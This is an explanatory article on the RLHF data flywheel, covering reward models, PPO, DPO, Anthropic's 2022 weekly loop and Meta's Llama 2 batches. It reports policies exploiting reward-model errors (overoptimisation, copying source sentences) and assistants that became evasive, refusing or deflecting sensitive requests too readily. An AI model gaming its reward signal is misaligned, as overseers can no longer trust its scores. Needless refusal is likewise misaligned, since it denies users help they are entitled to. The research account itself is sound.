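# The data flywheel for language-model assistants: how policies, rankings and reward models improve one another in rounds

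## How the loop works and why each step can strengthen the next

A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers written requests. It runs on a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This pretraining gives the network fluency and considerable knowledge, but it doesn't make the network an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. Developers therefore train the network further. One long-standing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements about which of several answers is better.

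Developers can apply the method once or in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several answers to each of many prompts, people or other judges rank those answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the assistant is trained to earn high scores from that network. The retrained assistant then generates the answers for the next round. Engineers call this loop a data flywheel, after the heavy wheel that stores the energy of each push, because each round should make the next one more productive. Under some conditions, however, the assistant drifts away from what its developers want over several rounds, while the loop's own scores still look good.

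### The parts of a round

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

The loop has to start from a policy that can already produce passable answers, usually a supervised model trained to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples and judged outputs, and the supervised stage used some 13,000 prompts.

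Because the policy is probabilistic, developers can draw several different answers, called candidate responses, to one prompt. An annotator then ranks the candidates by judging which are better for that prompt. A ranking of two candidates is called a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine candidates at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons and the annotator reads the prompt only once.

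In a loop, ranking two answers on the same screen has an advantage over scoring them, because there is no rating scale that can drift as the policy changes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10, and found that the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the changing policy's output.

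The reward model turns rankings into scores. (Anthropic's 2022 paper on the subject calls it a preference model.) Developers usually take a copy of the supervised model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, and train it on the comparisons. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

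Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the chance that the higher-scoring one wins rises towards certainty as the gap grows. Writing $y_w$ for the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers in a pair the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the other answer 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero.

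The loop assumes that a numerical reward can represent what users want and that a neural network can approximate that reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) states both assumptions. It adds a limitation that matters for most of what follows, which is that with limited feedback the network will assign wrong values to inputs unlike those in its training data.

Training the policy to maximise $r$ alone goes badly. Ziegler and colleagues print samples from a policy that they trained without restraint to continue stories in a positive tone, and the text collapses into exclamation marks and repeated words. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the supervised model:

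$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, measured in nats. At 1 nat, a typical answer is about 2.7 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, the larger of the two final policies ended 14 nats from its supervised model, so its typical summary was more than a million times as probable as under the supervised model. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A flywheel tries to loosen this second restraint by updating the reward model along with the policy.

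### Three ways to update the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network estimates the average score for answers to that prompt. The score minus this estimate is the advantage $A$. Training follows the gradient $\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of answers that did worse. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far a single update may move the policy. PPO can improve a policy a great deal, but it takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues report about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. PPO always trains on fresh samples from the current policy, but in the standard set-up the reward model stays frozen, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes.

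Rejection sampling is simpler. The policy generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the top one. They can serve that answer directly, which is usually called "best-of-N", or train the policy on it. Stiennon and colleagues note that best-of-N selection moves the policy by exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is 1.8 nats for $N = 16$ and only 5.2 for $N = 512$. The method is conservative because it can return only answers that the starting policy would sometimes have produced.

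Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But if one solves the equation for $r$, then $Z(x)$ enters as the same added term for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. The term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

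$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Each training step in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO assumes that both answers came from the reference policy. When they came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the two models. Basic DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, so a developer who wants a loop has to generate and rank new pairs between runs.

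### Why one step should help the next

In the first round, a supervised model writes the candidate answers, and the better that model is, the closer its answers are to what the finished assistant will write. From the second round onwards, the previous round's policy writes the candidates, and its answers are closer still. These candidates and their rankings are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the current policy rather than an older or different model. Practitioners use the term a little loosely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies it to preference data from the current family of models.

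Candidates can also be useful for reasons other than closeness to the current policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training a policy with DPO on candidates from its own distribution did not always work well, and that candidates from a more distant distribution could even improve performance. The paper concludes that the diversity and quality of the candidates matter in their own right. The step from a better policy to better candidates therefore assumes that the policy still produces varied answers, since candidates that are all alike cannot be ranked. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the gap between policy and data as a setting to tune, and tries six versions of it to compare algorithms at their best.

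Next, annotators rank the current policy's answers, so that their effort goes into comparing the kind of answers the next update will work on. Comparing two clumsy answers helps a reward model recognise clumsiness, but it doesn't help it choose between two fluent answers when one contains a subtle error, and such choices arise once the policy has improved.

Each new round assumes that annotators can still tell better outputs from worse ones as the policy improves. This became harder in the data of Stiennon and colleagues, where agreement with the researchers ranged from about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest comparisons (a supervised model's summary against a human one) to about 65% for the least proficient on pairs of samples from a single trained policy. Annotators also have to apply the same standard from round to round. To check this, the same team included comparisons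 between the supervised model and the human summaries in most batches and found that the win rate stayed roughly constant.

The step from rankings to reward model has the firmest theoretical support. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write $\pi^1$ for the supervised model whose answers people ranked and $\pi^i$ for the policy at a later step of training. With unlimited comparisons, reward-model training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that best fit human preferences on answers from $\pi^1$. The policy update needs $\theta^*$, the best fit on answers from $\pi^i$. By definition

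$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

and in general the two sides agree only before the policy has moved. More labels on old answers cannot close the gap. The argument depends on the premise that no setting of the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve is the wrong line for the next stretch, however many points one measures on the first; a model that could bend to match the whole curve would not have this trouble, given enough points, but nobody claims that reward models are so good.

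It is less clear that the cure has to be fresh rankings. Ackermann and colleagues propose to keep the old comparisons and reweight them, counting each one in proportion to how much more probable its two answers have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

Without any new labels, this reweighting gave better final policies than standard PPO or DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Some of the flywheel's gains from new data may therefore be available from old data. However, the method's error bound grows with the largest weight, and the weights grow very large as the policy moves away, so reweighting should help most early on and least later in a long-running loop, when it is needed.

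Recent work mostly supports training reward models on data close to the policy's own outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound in which such data shrink the mismatch term, though it gives no rule for how many labels to collect. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a trend towards updating the reward model and the policy together. The most telling measurement comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. Reward models that came from a different model line than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompt, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but lagged when used for PPO training. This is expected if closeness matters, because best-of-N chooses among answers the starting policy already gives, while PPO moves the policy away from them.

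Last comes the policy update. If the reward model is accurate around the current policy, the developers can loosen the KL penalty, or restart it from the new policy, and push on. Stiennon and colleagues showed what happens when the push outruns the accuracy. They trained a series of policies against one fixed reward model with progressively weaker penalties. Annotators preferred the results at first, then liked them less and less, and at the far end the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. This is overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. (Researchers who study it in simulation let a known scoring function, the gold reward, play the part of the human, so that they can see both curves.)

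The update thus assumes that a higher score still means a better answer. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra object that developers take this for granted although it is "not proven", and they note that reward models typically reach only 60 to 75% accuracy on comparisons held back from training. That accuracy is better than it sounds, because people also disagree about which answer is better. In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But average accuracy on held-out comparisons of old candidates is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual, high-scoring answers that optimisation favours.

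### A worked example

A toy calculation shows how much a stale reward model can cost. Its inputs are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the true quality of an answer and its reward score are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and that quality has standard deviation $s$. Expected quality rises by $r \times s$ for each standard deviation of reward score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-scoring of 16 answers raises expected quality by $1.77 \times r \times s$. Suppose the policy then learns to produce answers as good as the selected ones, and we sample and select again. The new candidates are more alike, so $s$ drops to 0.8.

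| Step | Spread of quality, $s$ | Correlation, $r$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Round 2, stale reward model | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Round 2, refreshed reward model | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

After two rounds, the refreshed loop reaches 1.84 and the stale one 1.48. Even with a reward model that kept its full correlation of 0.6, the second round would add only 0.85, because the candidates differ less from one another. Returns diminish in both cases, but faster with a stale reward model.

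Most of the fall to 0.3 follows from selection alone. If the new policy reproduces exactly the distribution of the best of 16, the variance of the old reward score among its answers is about 30% of what it was, the spread of quality is about 0.86, and the correlation between score and quality is roughly 0.38. Each score is as accurate as before, but selection has removed most of the differences the old reward model could detect, and those that still separate good answers from bad ones are largely differences it could never detect. Errors on unfamiliar text then lower the correlation further. Retraining therefore helps only if the new rankings reveal differences that the old reward model missed.

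Closer candidates also make each annotator's label less informative. If quality is measured on the Bradley-Terry scale, annotators pick the better of two answers 88% of the time when the gap is 2, and 62% of the time when it is 0.5. One label gives about 0.47 bits of information about which answer is better for the wide pair, and about 0.04 bits for the close pair. A majority vote of roughly twenty annotators on the close pair would be needed to match the accuracy of one annotator on the wide pair. When $s$ falls from 1 to 0.8, the average gap between two random candidates falls from 1.13 to 0.90, so each round produces rankings that are better targeted but noisier.

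Practice partly supports this. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than discarding them.

### From continuous collection to batches

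Ziegler and colleagues ran the loop on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected rankings continuously while PPO was running, sampling from the current policy and retraining the reward model 19 times. They also trained policies offline, collecting all rankings of the original model's samples before PPO began.

Continuous collection made no difference for continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, where annotators split 50–50 on one task and 48–52 on the other. It seemed to help with summaries. When each method used 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the policy from continuous collection on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The Reddit figure comes from the paper's results table; its introduction gives 71%.) The team warned of large differences between training runs, so these figures are only suggestive. They thought the style tasks might need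 very little data. That fits the argument above, because a reward model doesn't have time to go stale if the policy needs to shift only a little.

A bug in data gathering, reward-model training or policy training stopped all three, and engineers often had to switch the loop off and debug one piece at a time. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the vendor identified a careless annotator, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's labels. Even when every part of the loop worked, the summarising policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96 to 4 on Reddit, probably because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy, and the loop reinforced that shortcut.

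Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting rankings in batches was the better compromise. Annotators rank a batch of answers, the rankings are used to train the reward model, and the policy is then trained with the reward model frozen. The new policy generates the next batch. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan the following year for Reddit summaries, retraining each reward model on all the labels collected so far. The slower pace gave them time to train annotators and check their work. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those of a supervised model ten times its size. The result doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the loop, because the team sampled from whichever policies "seemed best at the time" and changed its procedures along the way.

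Ouyang and colleagues applied the same scheme to general requests when they trained InstructGPT. They state that the ranking and training steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the current best policy. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, which is strong evidence for learning from rankings. It is only weak evidence for the flywheel, because the paper reports that most of the comparisons came from supervised models.

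Batches have since become the commercial norm. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers rankings weekly for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes the model will visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week. He concedes that the need for on-policy rankings "is not well documented", and relies on company reports such as *Llama 2* (2023), where reward models and chat models improved together as the rankings accumulated. Anthropic had already run the loop in weekly rounds in 2022.

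## Anthropic's weekly loop of 2022

Anthropic turned to weekly rounds because its reward models were least reliable on the answers they scored highest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a shortage of rankings for such answers. Anthropic used each new policy to write more of them for ranking, then tested whether the fresh rankings helped more than an equal number of old ones.

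The starting policy had 52 billion parameters. The team used context distillation instead of a supervised model, training the network to answer as if every prompt were preceded by sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers then chatted with it about whatever they liked. At each turn they picked one of two answers and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer.

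The team largely let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and vetted them by reading samples of their writing rather than by checking their choices. When the researchers later labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The answers came from three kinds of model over the course of the project:

| Data set | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
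|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting policy | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting policy, usually the best of 16 answers according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies from successive rounds of reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers call the combined base and rejection-sampling data the static data. They ran most of their experiments on it while still collecting the online data.

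### Where the reward model became unreliable

A reward model is well calibrated if its scores accurately predict how often people choose one answer over another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than predicted.

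When the team kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model agreed with workers less often as the threshold rose. Bai and colleagues offer several reasons. Good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, which makes it harder to predict which one a worker will prefer. New rankings can supply more examples of good answers, but they don't make closely matched pairs easier to judge. Accuracy should therefore fall as the policy improves, even if the loop works perfectly.

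One failure of the reward model shows what a policy might exploit. Researchers wrote two answers by hand to a question about how American presidential elections work. The first was an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The second was a fluent explanation that gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win (there are 538). The reward model scored the second answer much higher. It had trained only on text from language models, which may be why it went so wrong on handwritten answers. But reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, so it tends to find answers that exploit errors like this one if the policy is able to write them.

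The team split the static comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half to see when such exploitation begins. They trained policies against one reward model and used the other only as a check. Both scores should rise together if the policy is improving, but the training score should rise faster if the policy is exploiting quirks of the reward model it trains against. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples (answers it wrote that were then scored), after which the training score rose above the check. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

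The figure of 150,000 is specific to this set-up. Each reward model had only half the data, which probably made the split happen earlier. But both halves came from the same workers judging the same kinds of answer, so the two reward models may have shared mistakes that the test could not reveal. For example, a worker who likes a confident tone will show that preference in both halves. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason and treat comparisons by people as the more rigorous test.

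Little else constrained the policy. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, and the policy typically stayed within 100 nats of its starting point, so the penalty reduced its reward by less than 0.1 points. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

They also measured how far the policy had to move. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the policy moves a small distance $t$ from its starting point $\pi_0$ in some direction $\delta$, so that $\pi = \pi_0 + t\delta$. To leading order,

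$$\Delta r = t\sum_y \delta(y)\,r(y), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The reward grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence in proportion to $t^2$, so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence, and a frozen reward model soon becomes less accurate on the policy's outputs.

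### The weekly round

In the last phase of the project, the team ran the loop roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers talked to the best policies available, and the team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and retrained the reward models and then the policies. The new comparisons came from near the top of the score range, where the reward model had too few examples. The researchers acknowledge that the word "online" is a little misleading here, because they trained new models from scratch in each round instead of continually updating one policy and one reward model. Later researchers tested this choice in simulation. Meta adopted the weekly method for its Llama 2 chat models the following year.

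The data changed in the intended direction. When the team scored held-out answers from all three data sets with the final reward model, rejection-sampling answers scored higher than base answers, and online answers scored higher still, with many more at the top of the range. This evidence is partly circular, because the team had trained the online policies with earlier reward models that shared much of the final model's training data.

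Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which leaves workers with less to choose between. The team therefore deployed several policies at once, using snapshots from different points in a training run and from different weeks. The two answers a worker compared could come from the same policy or from different ones.

When a pair of answers came from two policies, the worker's choice also counted as a win for one policy over the other, and the win rates showed whether the latest training had helped. The researchers say only that using several policies "(perhaps)" made the data more diverse. A drawback is that an older snapshot's answers are further from what the newest policy writes.

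### The equal-size comparison

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policy to policies trained on the static data. But the online policy also had the advantages of a data set about 20% larger and training settings that the team had since improved. For example, reinforcement learning now made four passes over each batch of samples instead of one, and the reward model could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

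Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies. It trained one reward model on the base helpfulness data, about 44,000 comparisons, and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. It then trained one policy against each reward model, with identical settings and for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

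The team had worried that the number of comparisons or the training settings might explain the difference, but both were the same. Comparisons of better answers were therefore more useful, on average, than additional comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which is most of what a developer needs to know when deciding how to spend the next month's labelling budget.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why the mixture won, because the two data sets differ in several ways at once. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs an early reward model but no reinforcement learning or weekly cycle. The experiment didn't test an equal-sized mixture of base and rejection-sampling data, which would have shown how much the online third added. The mixture's answers also came from many models, whereas the base data had one source. That variety alone may have made the reward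 model harder to exploit.

The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality probably rose, so the later comparisons may have been more careful. The prompts for reinforcement learning differed too, because the team took them from each data set's conversations and added prompts written by a language model. The conversations differed because workers who get a sensible first answer will ask different follow-up questions from workers who get a poor one. Finally, some workers in the online phase could rewrite an answer, and the team recorded the rewrite as better than the original. This is probably the least important difference, since rewrites made up less than 10% of the online data and so at most about 3% of the mixture.

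The judges came from the same workforce that had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a policy satisfies those particular people, but not that their judgements capture what the developers care about. The problem affects both policies in the equal-size comparison, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but "preferred" here means only preferred by members of that workforce.

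An older experiment separates the effect of when rankings are collected from the effect of annotator quality. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. In one set of tests, a program made the comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher true score, so their quality could not improve over time. Agents did poorly if all the labels came at the start of training, even with the same number of labels. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. This supports the idea that fresh comparisons help by themselves. The effect may well be larger for these agents than for an assistant, because an untrained agent has more to learn than a language model that already writes passable answers.

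Researchers still use Anthropic's published comparisons to study the question. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a scoring model on them, then uses it to relabel the pairs and judge the results. This prevents changes in the workforce from affecting the experiment, but it also means that no people do either task.

### Signs of strain

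The team trained the final reward model on all three kinds of data and tested it on held-out comparisons from each. It matched the workers' choices 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. Its predictions carried about half as much information about the workers' choices on online pairs as on base pairs.

Bai and colleagues were encouraged by this drop in accuracy because it suggested that workers were now comparing good answers with other good answers, and that the loop was capturing distinctions rejection sampling had missed. That is probably part of the explanation, but the online set was also the smallest, so the reward model had fewer examples of that kind to learn from. More data of the old kind would not have helped much, because doubling the number of comparisons added only about one percentage point of accuracy in the team's fit to the static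 helpfulness data. The drop is steeper when a reward model hasn't yet trained on the newer answers at all. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a consumer chat product, accuracy on later batches was only about 50 to 60%.

The team also converted the crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, chess ratings in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One point of reward is equivalent to about 174 Elo points, so the researchers could compare these scores with the reward model's predictions. The policies improved a good deal over training, but by significantly less than predicted.

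Some of the gap came from the way the team measured the reward. During training, they scored a policy on held-out prompts from earlier conversations, so other models had written all the assistant's previous turns and the policy wrote only the last one. In the crowdworker tests, the two policies being compared wrote every turn. When the team scored those conversations with the reward model, the predicted improvement shrank considerably, perhaps because a policy does worse after its own earlier answers than after another model's good ones.

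The researchers had also suspected that score differences don't add up as the formula requires. If one answer leads a second by two points and the second leads a third by two, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first to the third 98% of the time, but their actual choices may not be so lopsided. To test whether the size of the scores caused the gap, the researchers recomputed the Elo scores using only which answer in each pair the reward model scored higher. This made little difference. The remaining gap came from pairs in which people preferred the answer that the reward model scored lower.

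Weekly retraining can't close that gap completely, because the data always lags somewhat behind the newest policy. Developers who watch only the reward will overestimate their progress, and in this project the overestimate was large enough to matter.

The loop is also limited by how well crowdworkers can spot errors. Their instructions said that lying isn't helpful and told them to reward honest answers, but the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", one online policy traced it to a medieval Latin "gaolium", while a human writer gave "gabiola". Few annotators would catch that error without a dictionary. When a policy's errors are this subtle, annotators no longer mark them down reliably, so collecting new rankings more often doesn't solve the problem.

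### Why the assistant became evasive

The harmlessness work had a problem that more data of the same kind might not have fixed. Many earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Part of the cause was that red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. This suited the study of harmful behaviour because, as *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains, two replies per turn gave workers twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. The team could still train a reward model on the results by treating the other reply as the better one.

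The better of two replies could still be bad. Each conversation continued from the worse reply, so it tended to get worse as it went on. The reward model learned what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it had no examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, such as explaining why the request is dangerous and trying to talk the user out of it. The researchers nicknamed an assistant that does this a "hostage negotiator".

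A flat "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on such data, so the policy only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. Learning to be helpful is much harder. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's answers scored at the extreme upper end of the range found in the comparison data, while its answers to helpfulness prompts still scored well inside that range. The team concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness and probably underoptimised helpfulness.

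Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in the data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Training on both reduced the conflict, especially in larger reward models. As a stopgap for the policy, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem.

The harmlessness data consisted of 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. None came from the weekly rounds, and 42,000 contained answers from the starting policy. Fresh comparisons might have helped, since a better policy sometimes writes a good reply that workers can compare with a worse one. But a policy that has already learned to refuse will offer two refusals, and ranking them cannot reward an explanation that neither contains. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that refusal is easy to learn and hard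 to improve on if the goal treats it as the least harmful reply.

Anthropic planned to have workers choose the best reply instead. In early trials, this had confused people because they were trying to provoke harmful behaviour while rewarding harmless behaviour, and they often made mistakes. Anthropic would first have to write instructions that resolved this conflict.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) put more of the blame on how workers judged replies. They wrote that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and mentioned the choice of the more harmful reply as another possible cause. The two accounts are compatible, because workers with few good replies to choose from and no instruction to prefer an explanation had little reason to rank anything above a refusal.

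For the new project, the team told evaluators to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless answers. The team trained another policy on the old human comparisons and had evaluators rate it under the new instructions. Its harmlessness rating fell later in training, probably because the policy was becoming more evasive. The reward model had been rewarding evasiveness all along, and the old instructions gave evaluators no reason to mark it down.

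Anthropic then replaced the human harmlessness labels with 182,831 comparisons that a language model had judged against written principles. It also changed the policy that wrote the candidate answers, first training it on answers that an earlier assistant had criticised and revised. Those revisions rarely avoided the subject. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new judge from that of the better candidates. Too much training still led to overoptimisation, and some policies became overly harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most red-teaming prompts.

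## Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with publicly available weights, together with chat versions trained in weekly rounds much like Anthropic's. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic, and *Llama 2* gives figures for each weekly batch. A year later the company ran six rounds for Llama 3 and changed several parts of the recipe. Meta changed its procedure again in 2025, but these two earlier loops show how rankings change over successive rounds and what a policy can lose between them.

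### Fourteen weekly batches

Llama 2's loop started from a supervised model trained on 27,540 written examples. Meta's researchers compared 180 of the human-written answers with the model's own and were surprised that the model's were often as good. They concluded that they should spend more of the annotation budget on rankings. They also argued that a policy trained by imitation can't write better than its best annotators, even though annotators can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

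For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different model variants. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The annotator rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. For safety, it told annotators to write prompts that might provoke a dangerous answer.

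Before training each new version of the policy, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it has learned from. There were 14 batches, and these five show the trend:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per example, including the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
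| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because more annotators joined and because they became quicker. The first seven batches contain 20% of all the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%. Meta kept the old comparisons, but because the later batches were larger, the final reward models learned mostly from answers by late versions of the policy.

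Over the same period, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to better policies, which more often produce two good answers. The prompts also changed, because Meta asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to complex ones. Answers to prompts from later batches earned lower reward scores, which suggests that the prompts became harder. Near-ties became more common even though one might expect harder prompts to separate a good answer from a bad one more clearly.

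Lambert's review of *Llama 2* put the cost of these rankings at about $25 million at market rates, or nearly $18 per comparison. By the final weeks, Meta was spending a good part of that money on pairs of responses that annotators could barely tell apart.

### Two reward models and a margin

Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflict when used to train a single reward model, so Meta trained a separate one for each. Both started from a chat model checkpoint so that they would contain roughly the same knowledge as the policy. Without that knowledge, a reward model might give high scores to confident fabrications because it could not detect them.

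Each reward model was more accurate on its own subject. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness comparisons, against 56.2% for the safety model. On safety comparisons, the safety model was slightly more accurate, at 64.5% against 62.8%.

During PPO training, Meta combined the two scores with a rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

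Scores run from 0 to 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. Tagging the prompts was a second safeguard. The combined reward didn't solve the problem Anthropic had encountered, and Meta warned that the finished assistant sometimes refused too readily or added too many safety details.

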